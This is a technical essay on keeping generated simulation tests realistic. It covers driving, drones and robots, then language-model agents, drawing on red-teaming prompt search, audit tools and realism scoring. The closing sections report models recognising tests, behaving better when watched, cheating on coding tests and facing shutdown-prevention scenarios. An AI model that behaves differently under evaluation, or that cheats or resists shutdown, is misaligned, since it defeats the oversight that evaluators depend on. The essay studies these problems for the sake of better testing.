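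The researchers divided the explanations into 141 remarks. The largest group, 46 remarks, was about the look of the cars, scenery and other objects. Only 25 were about the position and number of things in traffic, and ten were about traffic rules. A general question about realism therefore produces many answers about graphics, and a tester could raise the ratings by using a better renderer. The ratings also varied with the participants' age.

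Participants also felt significantly safer when they could control the car's speed, although the car still steered itself.

Narrower questions are easier to answer consistently. In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026), two assessors used a four-point scale, from "Match" to "No Match", to compare crashes rebuilt in a simulator with the original crash reports. For T-intersections, nearly 90% of the ratings were in the top two grades. A test generated by search has no original, but the assessor can compare it with the nearest recording and say what differs and whether that difference could occur on the same road.

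A good check also includes real traffic. The tester can replay recordings of it in the same simulator and mix them with the generated tests, without telling the assessors which are which. If the assessors judge 25% of the generated tests unrealistic, but also 20% of the recordings, the search is probably not the cause of most of their objections.

Two assessors can agree often without having much in common. If each calls 90% of the scenes realistic, they will agree on 82% by chance alone (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

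κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With an observed agreement of 88%, κ is 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The assessors in this example probably need clearer instructions before anyone relies on their ratings.

### Asking a language model

A language model could rate thousands of scenarios for the cost of a few human assessments, but the tester first has to check that its ratings are valid. The model can rate the same blind mixture of recordings and generated tests as the human assessors, and the tester can then calculate κ between the model and each assessor. If the model's ratings agree with the assessors' ratings about as well as those agree with each other, the model is good enough to sort a large batch by realism, with people checking a sample of the scenarios rated most and least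 realistic.

Some problems are specific to language models. The wording of a scenario may affect the rating, so the tester should describe a few scenarios in several ways and see whether the rating changes. A text description may also omit the detail that makes a scene impossible, such as two cars overlapping by half a metre. A fluent account of an event is also weak evidence that it happened, since Parashar and Fan's model described crashes that never happened.

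The judge should also be a different model from any that helped generate the tests, because the same model would make the same errors about traffic in both roles. If the search uses the judge's rating in its fitness function, the rating is no longer an independent check, for the same reason that the distance isn't when the search uses it.

### Realistic scenarios in an unfaithful simulator

Every check so far concerns the scenario, but an ordinary scenario can fail because the simulator models the physics or renders the images incorrectly. Birchler and colleagues describe speed bumps in the BeamNG simulator that have sharp edges, unlike real ones, and damage a car even at a reasonable speed. DeepScenario's first author told Song and colleagues that in its simulator a vehicle could fly into the air after a collision. Measuring the distance between scenario descriptions would not reveal either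 fault.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, which blames the simulator for any failure that doesn't recur in others, builds this check into the search with a tool called MultiSim. The tool runs every test in two simulators. The tests are empty roads for systems that keep a car in its lane. MultiSim treats the following as separate objectives:

- how far the car strays from the centre of its lane in each simulator, which should be large
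- the difference between the simulators, which should be small
- the distance to earlier tests, which should be large, to keep the tests varied

The researchers tested three lane-keeping systems in the BeamNG, Donkey and Udacity simulators. They re-ran a sample of MultiSim's failures five times in the simulator that the search had not used, and counted a failure as valid only if it occurred every time. On average, 70% were valid. The figure was 65% for an earlier method, which searches in each simulator separately and compares the results afterwards, and 47% for searches in a single simulator.

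Part of this advantage comes from the set-up, because a failure from MultiSim has already occurred in two simulators and has to recur in only one more, while a failure from a single simulator has to recur in two. The single-simulator searches also generally found more failures in total. For DAVE-2, one of the three systems, searching in Udacity alone produced about as many valid failures as the best pair of simulators, so the main benefit of MultiSim there was fewer false alarms for engineers to inspect.

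The choice of simulators made a large difference. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures were valid for DAVE-2 and 98% for a second system, but only about a quarter for the third, TCP. With BeamNG and Udacity, 80% were valid for TCP. The researchers suggest that the simulators in the first pair differ mainly in physics and those in the second in how they draw the scene, so each pair suits systems with different weaknesses. They did not test this explanation. A team would do best to try several pairs in a short pilot.

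Running two simulators also takes time. For DAVE-2, the search with BeamNG and Donkey used 40% of its budget before finding the first valid failure, compared with 22–26% for searches with a single simulator. To save time, the researchers trained a classifier on earlier results to predict which tests the simulators would disagree on, and skipped those tests. This raised the share of valid failures for TCP from 26% to 44%, but lowered it for DAVE-2 from 98.5% to 93%.

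In the DAVE-2 run examined, the predicted disagreements lay between the roads on which the car failed and those on which it passed, where a small difference in steering or grip is enough to change the result. A search with a dissimilarity penalty gives up some severe failures for milder ones, so its failures may be closer to the border between passing and failing, and therefore more likely to depend on the simulator.

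Repeating tests is much harder for complete driving systems, because most work with only one simulator. In CoCoMagic, the recordings and the tests come from the same simulator, so an error in how the simulated traffic moves would affect both, and the distances between recordings and tests would stay small.

Simulators that agree with each other can still differ from the real road. Song and colleagues mention a method that performs the same manoeuvre on a proving ground and in the simulator, and accepts the simulation if the error stays within a set tolerance. They add that EU rules require manufacturers to evaluate any simulator they use for type approval. Testers don't have to stage a crash to make this comparison, since gentler manoeuvres can also reveal errors in the simulator. In the emergency-braking example, scenario C ended with a gap of 1.1 m. If track tests of gentler braking show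 that the simulated car stops 2 m shorter than the real one, the tester can't tell from the simulation whether scenario C is a near miss or a collision.

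## When should testers search beyond known conditions?

A dissimilarity penalty with a low threshold θ and a high strength c keeps the search near recorded situations. This suits a team that still has many everyday failures to fix, but it is a poor way to look for unexpected accidents.

### The case against a tight penalty

Each unusual condition is rare, but they combine in so many ways that a car regularly meets new combinations. For example, 20 conditions, such as low sun or debris on the road, form 190 pairs. If each condition is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, about one snapshot in 59 shows at least two. A reference set of 800 snapshots would then include about 14 such snapshots and lack most of the pairs. If severe accidents tend to happen when two things go wrong at once, a tight penalty steers the search away from many of their causes.

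A looser threshold removes much of this problem. If each condition is a category and a mismatch counts as 0.5, a test with low sun and debris is 0.5 away from a recording that differs only in having no debris. The test keeps its full fitness with θ at 0.5, but loses about three-quarters of it with θ at 0.3 and c at 6.66. Tests that combine three unusual conditions would usually still be farther than θ from any recording, because few recordings contain even two.

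Operating conditions also change after deployment. A new kind of scooter may spread through a city within months, and it will appear in the recordings only after the fleet has encountered it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to have processes for managing safety as new traffic scenarios appear. Engineers can write a few scenarios in advance for the changes they expect and add them to the reference set, labeled as invented. They can prepare for unexpected changes only by searching beyond that set.

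A large fleet will also meet some very rare events. Waymo's cars had driven 437 million km without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Over that distance, the chance of meeting a given situation that occurs once in ten billion kilometres is about 4%. If there are 100 different situations that rare, the chance of meeting at least one is about 99%.

This is a good argument for testing rare situations eventually, but not for starting with them, because even a system that fails in all 100 of them would fail that way only about once in 100 million kilometres. Once engineers have fixed the common defects, the rare ones make up most of the remaining risk, and a tight penalty then keeps the search from finding them.

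The hardest objection to answer is that an unrealistic test may expose a fault that also acts in ordinary conditions. Yousefizadeh and colleagues accept that artificial edge cases can reveal weaknesses, but they give priority to failures in conditions that the system has met recently or often. A search near the recordings will usually find such a fault in a more useful form, but it can miss one that does no visible harm there. In scenario A of the braking example, the car under test takes a second to start braking and still stays 27.6 m clear of the lead car, so the test passes. The delay causes a crash only when the gap is short or the lead car brakes hard.

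### What do standards and regulators ask for?

Safety standards give testers a reason to look beyond known conditions. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise from gaps in a system's specification or performance even when no part has broken, such as a camera missing a pedestrian in low sun. The standard divides scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Area 3 contains the unknown hazardous scenarios, and developers try to shrink it by finding them and then improving the system or restricting its use. A draft from ISO (2021) devotes a clause to evaluating this area, including the remaining risk from scenarios nobody has found.

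An unknown scenario may be close to the recordings, since a log can contain a dangerous situation that no engineer has noticed. Engineers may also know about conditions they have never recorded, such as heavy snow. A search that heavily penalizes distance from the recordings can therefore uncover some unknown hazards, but it can't support a claim that few remain elsewhere. ISO 34502, a standard on scenario-based safety evaluation, includes an annex on constrained random testing to find unknown critical scenarios (ISO, 2022).

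*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) limits what a manufacturer has to answer for by requiring that an active lane-keeping system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A scenario can be foreseeable without resembling any recording, because foreseeability depends on what a developer should have expected. Whether a collision is preventable depends on what a competent and careful driver could have done, and the regulation offers two driver models as guidance.

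In the simpler model, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking and 0.6 seconds more to reach full braking of 0.774 g. At 80 km/h, behind a car that brakes at 8 m/s², this driver needs a gap of about 34 m. The crash from a 20 m gap in the braking example would therefore count as unpreventable, although a car that reacts in 0.2 seconds would easily avoid it. A tester who discards every crash the model driver couldn't prevent would lose evidence of the slow reaction. Under the regulation, automated systems must avoid any collision they safely can, and they are expected to prevent some that the model driver can't.

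Whether a scenario counts as preventable also depends on how early the modelled driver starts to respond. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) compared models that brake fully only once they identify danger with one that slows gently in anticipation. Anticipation greatly reduced the number of unpreventable scenarios, and the regulation's second model now includes it. A generated test should therefore start early enough to show how the car came to be 20 m behind another at 80 km/h.

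The EU requirement to handle all reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios can extend to rare events, because the rules' definition of critical scenarios includes unexpected conditions with an "exceptionally low probability of occurrence". For valet parking, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires the car, at speeds of at most 30 km/h, to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in its path. It makes no exception for unforeseeable collisions, so a team testing such a system has little reason to use a tight penalty on scenarios that depart from known conditions.

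New UN rules cover driverless systems more generally. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026. They consist of UN Regulation No. 185 and a global technical regulation, because countries belong to two different agreements. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, Regulation No. 185 counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. Countries that use the global technical regulation, including the United States, must first go through their own national processes, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains.

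These rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on a manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of vehicles in service and safety case, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. A manufacturer whose evidence includes penalised searches would therefore have to justify its choice of θ and show how it looked for hazards beyond it.

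### How much realism does each purpose need?

Scenarios should stay closest to known conditions when the team is testing an update, because the team wants to know whether the new version drives worse in situations the fleet already meets. A seeded search with a low θ is a sensible default. The reference set must also include any new conditions the update is meant to handle. The team can also keep distant failures from earlier searches and rerun them on each new version. At two minutes each, 50 stored failures take an hour and 40 minutes to rerun, and they can reveal a regression that the penalised search wouldn't reach.

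A search for unknown hazards needs a high θ or no penalty, since a penalty based on the recordings steers the search away from the scenarios the team is looking for. The tester should still reject invalid inputs and physically impossible motion, and check whether a better driver could have avoided each crash. These checks don't depend on how often a scenario occurs, so rarity affects the order in which engineers address the failures, but not which failures the search may find.

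To estimate a failure rate, the team needs scenarios in the right proportions or with the right weights. Keeping scenarios close to the recordings can't replace either. But a search that strays further from the recordings can help prepare the estimate by finding failure regions that importance sampling might otherwise miss.

### How can one campaign cover near and distant scenarios?

A team that wants both kinds of evidence can run the same search at several thresholds, such as 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2. Severe failures at 0.3 need urgent work. If they appear only at 1.2, the team can inspect them for missing recordings and shared faults. The team should pool the results and sort them by dissimilarity, because the loosest search may also find failures close to a recording. However, each threshold needs its own simulations, including repeated runs to allow for chance.

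Changing θ during one search takes less computation. Starting low and raising θ whenever 100 tests pass without a new distinct failure prioritizes failures close to known conditions, and still produces useful results if the team has to stop early. Starting high and lowering θ works much like gradually strengthening the penalty, so it suits a reference set with several separate clusters, but not a short run.

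Splitting the budget is simpler and makes distant scenarios less likely to displace near ones. With 500 simulations, a team might use 400 for a penalised search and 100 for a loose one, with a separate population for each. The loose search's share should grow as the penalised search finds fewer new failures. This fits Song and colleagues' recommendation to combine approaches because each has its own weaknesses.

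Quality-diversity search keeps the most severe test it finds in each region of the scenario space. The tester divides the space into cells by a few features, such as road type and dissimilarity. The algorithm picks an occupied cell, changes its test slightly and simulates the result. It keeps the new test if it falls in an empty cell or is more severe than the test already in that cell.

With dissimilarity as one of the features, a severe distant failure can't displace a milder one near the recordings, and the search needs no penalty. The four tests used earlier to explain the Pareto front show how this works:

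| Test | Raw fitness | Dissimilarity | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.5 |

The search keeps tests 2, 3 and 4, whereas the Pareto front keeps test 1 instead of test 3. Keeping test 3 is useful if it involves a different defect, but losing test 1 could matter if it was the only failure very close to a recording. Narrower cells would keep both, but the simulations would be divided among more cells. If a run can simulate only about 107 pairs of scenarios, as in CoCoMagic, a grid of 100 cells leaves hardly any simulations for improving the test in each cell, so a dozen cells would be more realistic.

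Searching for variety can also find more failures. BehAVExplor, a related tool by Cheng and colleagues, divides each drive into short stretches and groups similar ones, such as following or overtaking a slow car. It keeps a passing test as a possible parent for new tests if the car behaved in a new way or came closer to a violation than in the parent test. It stores failing tests separately. On the driving system Apollo, the tool found 61.8% more violations on average than the methods it was compared with, and 7.2 more distinct violations than the best of them. But it doesn't reserve a place for each kind of scenario. It also doesn't measure closeness to recordings, so these figures don't measure how realistic the extra failures were.

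### Tracing a distant failure back

Tracing a failure back shows whether it depends on extreme conditions. The tester changes the failing scenario step by step into a recorded one, and simulates each step until the failure disappears. If x is the failing scenario and r the recording, each step is

x + t(r − x),

where t rises from 0 to 1.

In the braking example, the search ended with a scenario at 80 km/h, with a 2 m gap and the lead car braking at 8 m/s². Suppose the nearest recording is a near-crash at the same speed, in which the lead car was 25 m ahead and braked at 7 m/s². The distances in the table below are calculated after scaling the gap by its range of 2 to 40 m and the braking by its range of 1 to 8 m/s². The last two columns show the smallest gap during the run, first for the car under test, which starts braking after one second, and then for a car that starts after 0.2 seconds.

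| t | Starting gap (m) | Lead car's braking (m/s²) | Distance to recording | Car under test | Faster car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.62 | crash | crash |
| 0.25 | 7.75 | 7.75 | 0.47 | crash | 4.3 m |
| 0.5 | 13.5 | 7.5 | 0.31 | crash | 11.1 m |
| 0.75 | 19.25 | 7.25 | 0.16 | 0.2 m | 17.7 m |
| 1 | 25 | 7 | 0 | 7.2 m | 23.9 m |

Both cars crash in the original test, so that test alone doesn't show how they differ. The faster car stops crashing once the gap reaches about 4 m, when the scenario is still 0.57 from the recording. The slower car keeps crashing until the gap is about 19 m, when the scenario is only 0.16 from the recording. If θ is 0.2, the slower car's failure extends into the conditions that the penalty treats as realistic, and engineers should handle it like any other failure near the recording. They should list the faster car's crash as a rare hazard.

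The tester should check how the car fails at each step, because the cause may change from one step to the next. The tester should first simulate a few evenly spaced steps, since a failure can disappear and then return. Repeatedly halving the interval where the result changes then locates the border between passing and failing. With five steps and three halvings, a trace needs eight simulations, or about 16 minutes at two minutes each. If the simulator behaves differently from run to run, the tester should repeat the simulations near the border.

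Categorical attributes, such as whether a pedestrian is present, have no intermediate values, so the tester has to switch them one at a time. Replacing rain with the recording's dry weather, for example, shows whether the rain matters. When there are many attributes, a learned rule can suggest where to start. CoCoMagic uses RuleFit, which turns the branches of decision trees into if-then rules and selects a small set that predicts the result. If such a rule links the failures to a short gap and hard braking, the tester can first set everything else to its recorded values, then trace those two attributes.

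The nearest recording may also be a poor end point, because it might come from a sensor error or the straight path to it might pass through impossible scenarios, such as two cars overlapping. Tracing the failure towards several recordings guards against both problems. If the failure disappears early on every path, the team has some evidence that it depends on unusual conditions, but recordings of situations missing from the reference set could still change that conclusion.

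## Can the same method test drones and language-model agents?

To use the method on a new kind of system, a tester needs a way to describe the system's situations, a measure of the distance between them, a reference set and a measurable failure. These are fairly easy to provide for a drone that avoids obstacles. For a language-model agent (a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a terminal or an email account), the main difficulty is defining the distance.

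| Requirement | Obstacle-avoiding drone | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Route, and the size, position and rotation of each obstacle | Instructions, messages, tools, files and permissions |
| Distance | Differences in metres and degrees | No agreed measure |
| Reference set | Flight logs | Records of real conversations and tasks |
| Failure | Passing too close to an obstacle | Bad behaviour, usually as rated by another model |

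### Searching near a recorded flight

*Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella, 2023) starts from the log of a real flight. The log records the drone's path but may not include the size and position of the obstacles, so the paper's tool, later named Surrealist, first rebuilds the flight in simulation. It places an obstacle, simulates the flight and compares the simulated path with the recorded one using dynamic time warping. It then moves, resizes or rotates the obstacle, at first in steps of 4 m or 30°, and keeps any change that brings the paths closer. The steps double when changes in one direction keep helping and halve when neither direction helps.

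The recorded drone flew about 20 m across a parking area with a cargo container in the middle. The search ran ten times from each of two starting guesses. The average warping distance fell from 384 to 63 with one guess and from 116 to 59 with the other, and the largest gap between matched points fell to just over a metre. Repeated simulations of the same test were 58.5 apart on average, so the search came about as close as the simulator's randomness allowed.

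A matching path doesn't prove that the surroundings match, though. The obstacle's final size and position varied between runs while the paths stayed much the same. If the rebuilt container is too short, a later test that moves it could produce a crash that the real container would not cause.

The tool's other step searches for harder versions of a simulated flight. A version's fitness rises as the drone passes closer to the obstacles, with extra weight on the nearest one. In the experiment, a drone flew 50 m past a building-sized box and back, and the search could move a second box of the same size. The search took 37 layouts on average, or about four hours, to reduce the closest approach from 3.4 m to zero. The drone crashed in 25% of simulations of the final layouts and came within 1.5 m of a box in 84%, crashes included.

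The worst case was an intermediate spacing between the boxes, not an extreme as in the braking example. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) reports that the drone hesitated at this spacing and took a different path from one run to the next. When the boxes were closer together, the drone reliably flew around them.

Khatiri and colleagues ran the two steps in separate experiments. The search for harder versions started from a hand-built simulation, not from the rebuilt parking-area flight, and had no dissimilarity penalty. Only the starting layout, the small search budget and the rule that the second box could move but not change shape kept the tests plausible. The study therefore shows that a tool can rebuild a real flight and that it can find crashes near a chosen starting point, but not that those crashes are close to real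 flights.

A tester could penalize generated obstacle layouts that differ from layouts rebuilt from flight logs. Comparing flight paths would be a mistake at this stage, because a crash makes the path itself unusual.

### Later tests of drones and walking robots

Later studies have focused more on finding failures than on keeping tests close to recordings. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025) adapted Surrealist to a four-legged inspection robot from the Swiss company ANYbotics. They started from five hand-made layouts, such as a narrow corridor, and left rebuilding real runs to future work. In the 429 generated tests, one experimental navigation program succeeded 40.3% of the time and a newer one 71.2%.

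Eight ANYbotics engineers gave the tests an average of 4.3 out of 5 for realism and relevance, although only three had hands-on experience with the tool. One engineer objected that real industrial obstacles are rarely as uniform as the test's boxes and cylinders. When field tests revealed two new kinds of failure, the company's developers asked for simulated tests aimed at each.

ICST's *UAV Testing Competition* asks researchers for diverse tests that expose weaknesses in the drone autopilot PX4. Its 2025 rules scored failures and diversity separately and gave no credit for closeness to real flights. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (Shrinah, Bennett and Eder, 2026) uses the competition's missions to evaluate a neural network that predicts how close the drone will come to an obstacle. The network screens random layouts, and the simulator runs only the most promising ones.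 On average, 42% of the selected tests brought the drone within 1.5 m of an obstacle, compared with about 10% for the random generator. During the same screening, a tester could calculate how much each layout differs from recorded ones without running more simulations.

Repeating the failing tests on physical drones is a more direct check. In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) used simulation to find several failures that a drone system's developers had missed, and checked the outcomes in field tests with physical drones.

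These drone tests depend on timing more than on obstacles. In one, the pilot switches to a mode that holds the drone's position while it is taking off. The test failed in all 20 simulations when the switch came within a second, in 65% when it came after one to five seconds, and never after that. A measure of distance between such tests has to include the flight mode and the time of the command, because two tests with identical surroundings can differ in the detail that causes the failure.

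### Keeping generated prompts natural

For a language model, the search varies text. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) define the task in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* as searching for prompts that induce a chosen behaviour. The fitness score can be another model's rating of how bad the reply is. Unless it is constrained, the search can settle on strings that no user would type.

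One early restraint was a penalty for departing from an ordinary language model. Perez, Huang and colleagues used it in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), where one model learned to write questions that drew offensive replies from a chatbot. In its general form, the score for a prompt x is

R(x) − α × ln(p(x) / p₀(x)).

R is the rating of the reply, p is the probability that the search model writes prompt x, p₀ is the probability that the ordinary model writes it, and α is the penalty's strength. If the search model is 10,000 times as likely as the ordinary model to write a prompt, the natural logarithm of p/p₀ is about 9.2. With α at 0.1, the penalty lowers the prompt's score by about 0.92.

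A search model that maximised the average score would write each prompt with a probability proportional to

p₀(x) × exp(R(x)/α).

Suppose a bad reply scores 1 and any other reply scores 0, and one in a million ordinary prompts causes a bad reply. About 2% of the generated prompts would cause one with α at 0.1, and 99.8% would with α at 0.05. Either way, the failing prompts would keep the same relative frequencies as in the ordinary model's text, so the search would favour common failures over rare ones, which a distance to the nearest recording can't do.

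However, those proportions come from the ordinary model's training text, which may be very different from the requests a particular agent receives. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on the work of the research lab Transluce, argues that testers need to know how likely the failure-causing contexts are in deployment. It suggests measuring behaviour on real user data or building realistic simulated users. According to its profile in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce has also trained agents to write realistic prompts that elicit rare behaviours, and uses them to calculate a lower bound on how often a behaviour occurs.

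### Scoring an audit for realism

Agents need tests longer than a single prompt. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, a language model called the auditor plays the user and makes up the tools' responses while the model under test works on a task. Another model then rates the transcript for bad behaviour. The auditor chooses each message based on the previous replies and can go back to try another approach. This resembles search-based testing, but Petri doesn't keep a population of tests or combine them to produce new ones.

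Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that checks the auditor's messages for realism and requests a rewrite of any that seem implausible. Anthropic later transferred the tool's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, as Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations* reports. According to the current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the realism filter is off by default and requires a minimum score of 0.6 when a tester turns it on. The filter works like rejection beyond a threshold, but its score is a model's rating rather than a distance to recorded conversations.

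Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, show a judge model one audit and one real transcript, ask which is the test, and repeat this with other real transcripts. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge mistakes the audit for the real transcript. If the judge could not tell them apart, the rate would be 50%.

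The audits asked a coding agent to fix a bug but included a test it could not pass honestly. The win rate was 4.6% when the auditor had to invent everything and 32.8% when it had access to real system prompts (the standing instructions an agent receives), tool definitions and codebases. One set of real transcripts came entirely from the first author's use of a coding agent, so a high win rate means only that an audit resembles a narrow range of real use.

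When Kissane and colleagues paired real transcripts with each other, the judge also tended to mistake harmful requests for tests. A filter based on that judge would reject some situations that are both real and dangerous, much as a reference set of ordinary traffic penalises real near-crashes.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) makes realism part of the search. The model under test comments on the auditor's draft message, the auditor revises it, and the model under test picks the more realistic version. This roughly tripled the win rate for three of four models, though the rate stayed below 50%. The gain is not fully independent evidence, because the same model guided the revisions and judged the result. Using similar computing power for more attempts instead produced more concerning behaviour in less realistic audits, the same trade-off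 between severity and closeness seen with CoCoMagic.

### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a driving system, a language model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. An unrealistic test can therefore hide the model's real failures as well as produce false ones.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases it classifies as real and in 1% of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 99% of tests correctly and mislabels 5% of real cases as tests, testers will measure a failure rate of about 1%, while the rate in use is more than 9%.

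Models often recognise tests. Fortune (2025) reported that evaluators found signs of this in about 13% of transcripts from automated audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5, especially when the scenario was strange. In one transcript, the model replied, "I think you're testing me." Testers therefore have another reason to penalise odd scenarios. Telling a model that it is in real use doesn't solve the problem. Models told this in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) still put the probability that they were being tested at 15% to 55%.

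Tests built from real conversations are much harder to recognise as tests than traditional evaluations are. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares GPT-5.2's production conversations with simulated deployments and traditional evaluations. When prompted directly, a detector labelled 98.9–100% of the traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of the production conversations. The rate for simulated deployments was within a factor of 2.6 of the production rate, so at most about 14%. However, finding rare failures this way takes many conversations. If a failure occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations, testers need about 300,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

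It is much less clear how far recognition changes behaviour. In the coding audits, more realistic material did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. Having the tested model help revise the messages slightly increased concerning behaviour in two Claude models and slightly reduced it in GPT-5.5. The direction may vary because a model can also misbehave when it thinks the researchers want it to, the explanation named in the title of *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*.

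These comparisons miss any suspicion a model doesn't put into words, because they count only the transcripts in which it mentions a test. Making a test more realistic can also change what it tests. Anthropic reports that its classifier and rewritten scenarios together cut signs of test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. But several models also took less unprompted initiative, probably because the rewritten scenarios placed the opportunity to misbehave later and among mundane details, where some models missed it.

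Some scenarios look like tests because of their premise. In an audit by Kissane and colleagues, the model learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. Even with real prompts and tools, the win rate was near zero. A more detailed and plausible story raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real prompts and tools to that story raised it to 19.3%. Removing the shutdown would make the scenario more ordinary, but would also remove the behaviour under test.

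### Why distance between texts is a poor guide

In the driving examples, a small change in the numbers usually means a small change in the situation. This isn't true of text. "You may delete the backups" and "You may not delete the backups" differ by one word, but only the first permits an agent to delete the files. A request in English and its French translation share hardly any words but describe the same situation.

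Long transcripts make this worse. Two audits that share a 5,000-word system prompt and differ only in a ten-word sentence about permissions are about 99.8% identical as text. A neural network that turns text into a list of numbers can match a passage to its translation, but it may give the sentence about permissions too little weight, just as the image validators missed details that people noticed.

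A more promising approach is to describe each case by attributes of the agent's situation, such as which tools the agent has, what it may do with them, who gave the instructions, whether the instructions conflict, and how much harm a mistake could cause. The tester could then use the heterogeneous distance on these attributes to find the recording nearest to each generated case, and ask people whether the two resemble each other in a sample of cases. The attributes would leave out wording, so the tester would still need a separate check for phrases that reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

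Even a good distance measure would answer only part of the question. Anthropic notes that the implications of an audit failure for deployment depend on whether a similar set-up could plausibly arise and whether the model would behave the same way outside the audit. A scenario's closeness to recorded situations is evidence that a similar set-up could arise. To learn whether the model would behave the same way, testers have to compare its behaviour in audits with its behaviour in matching real cases.
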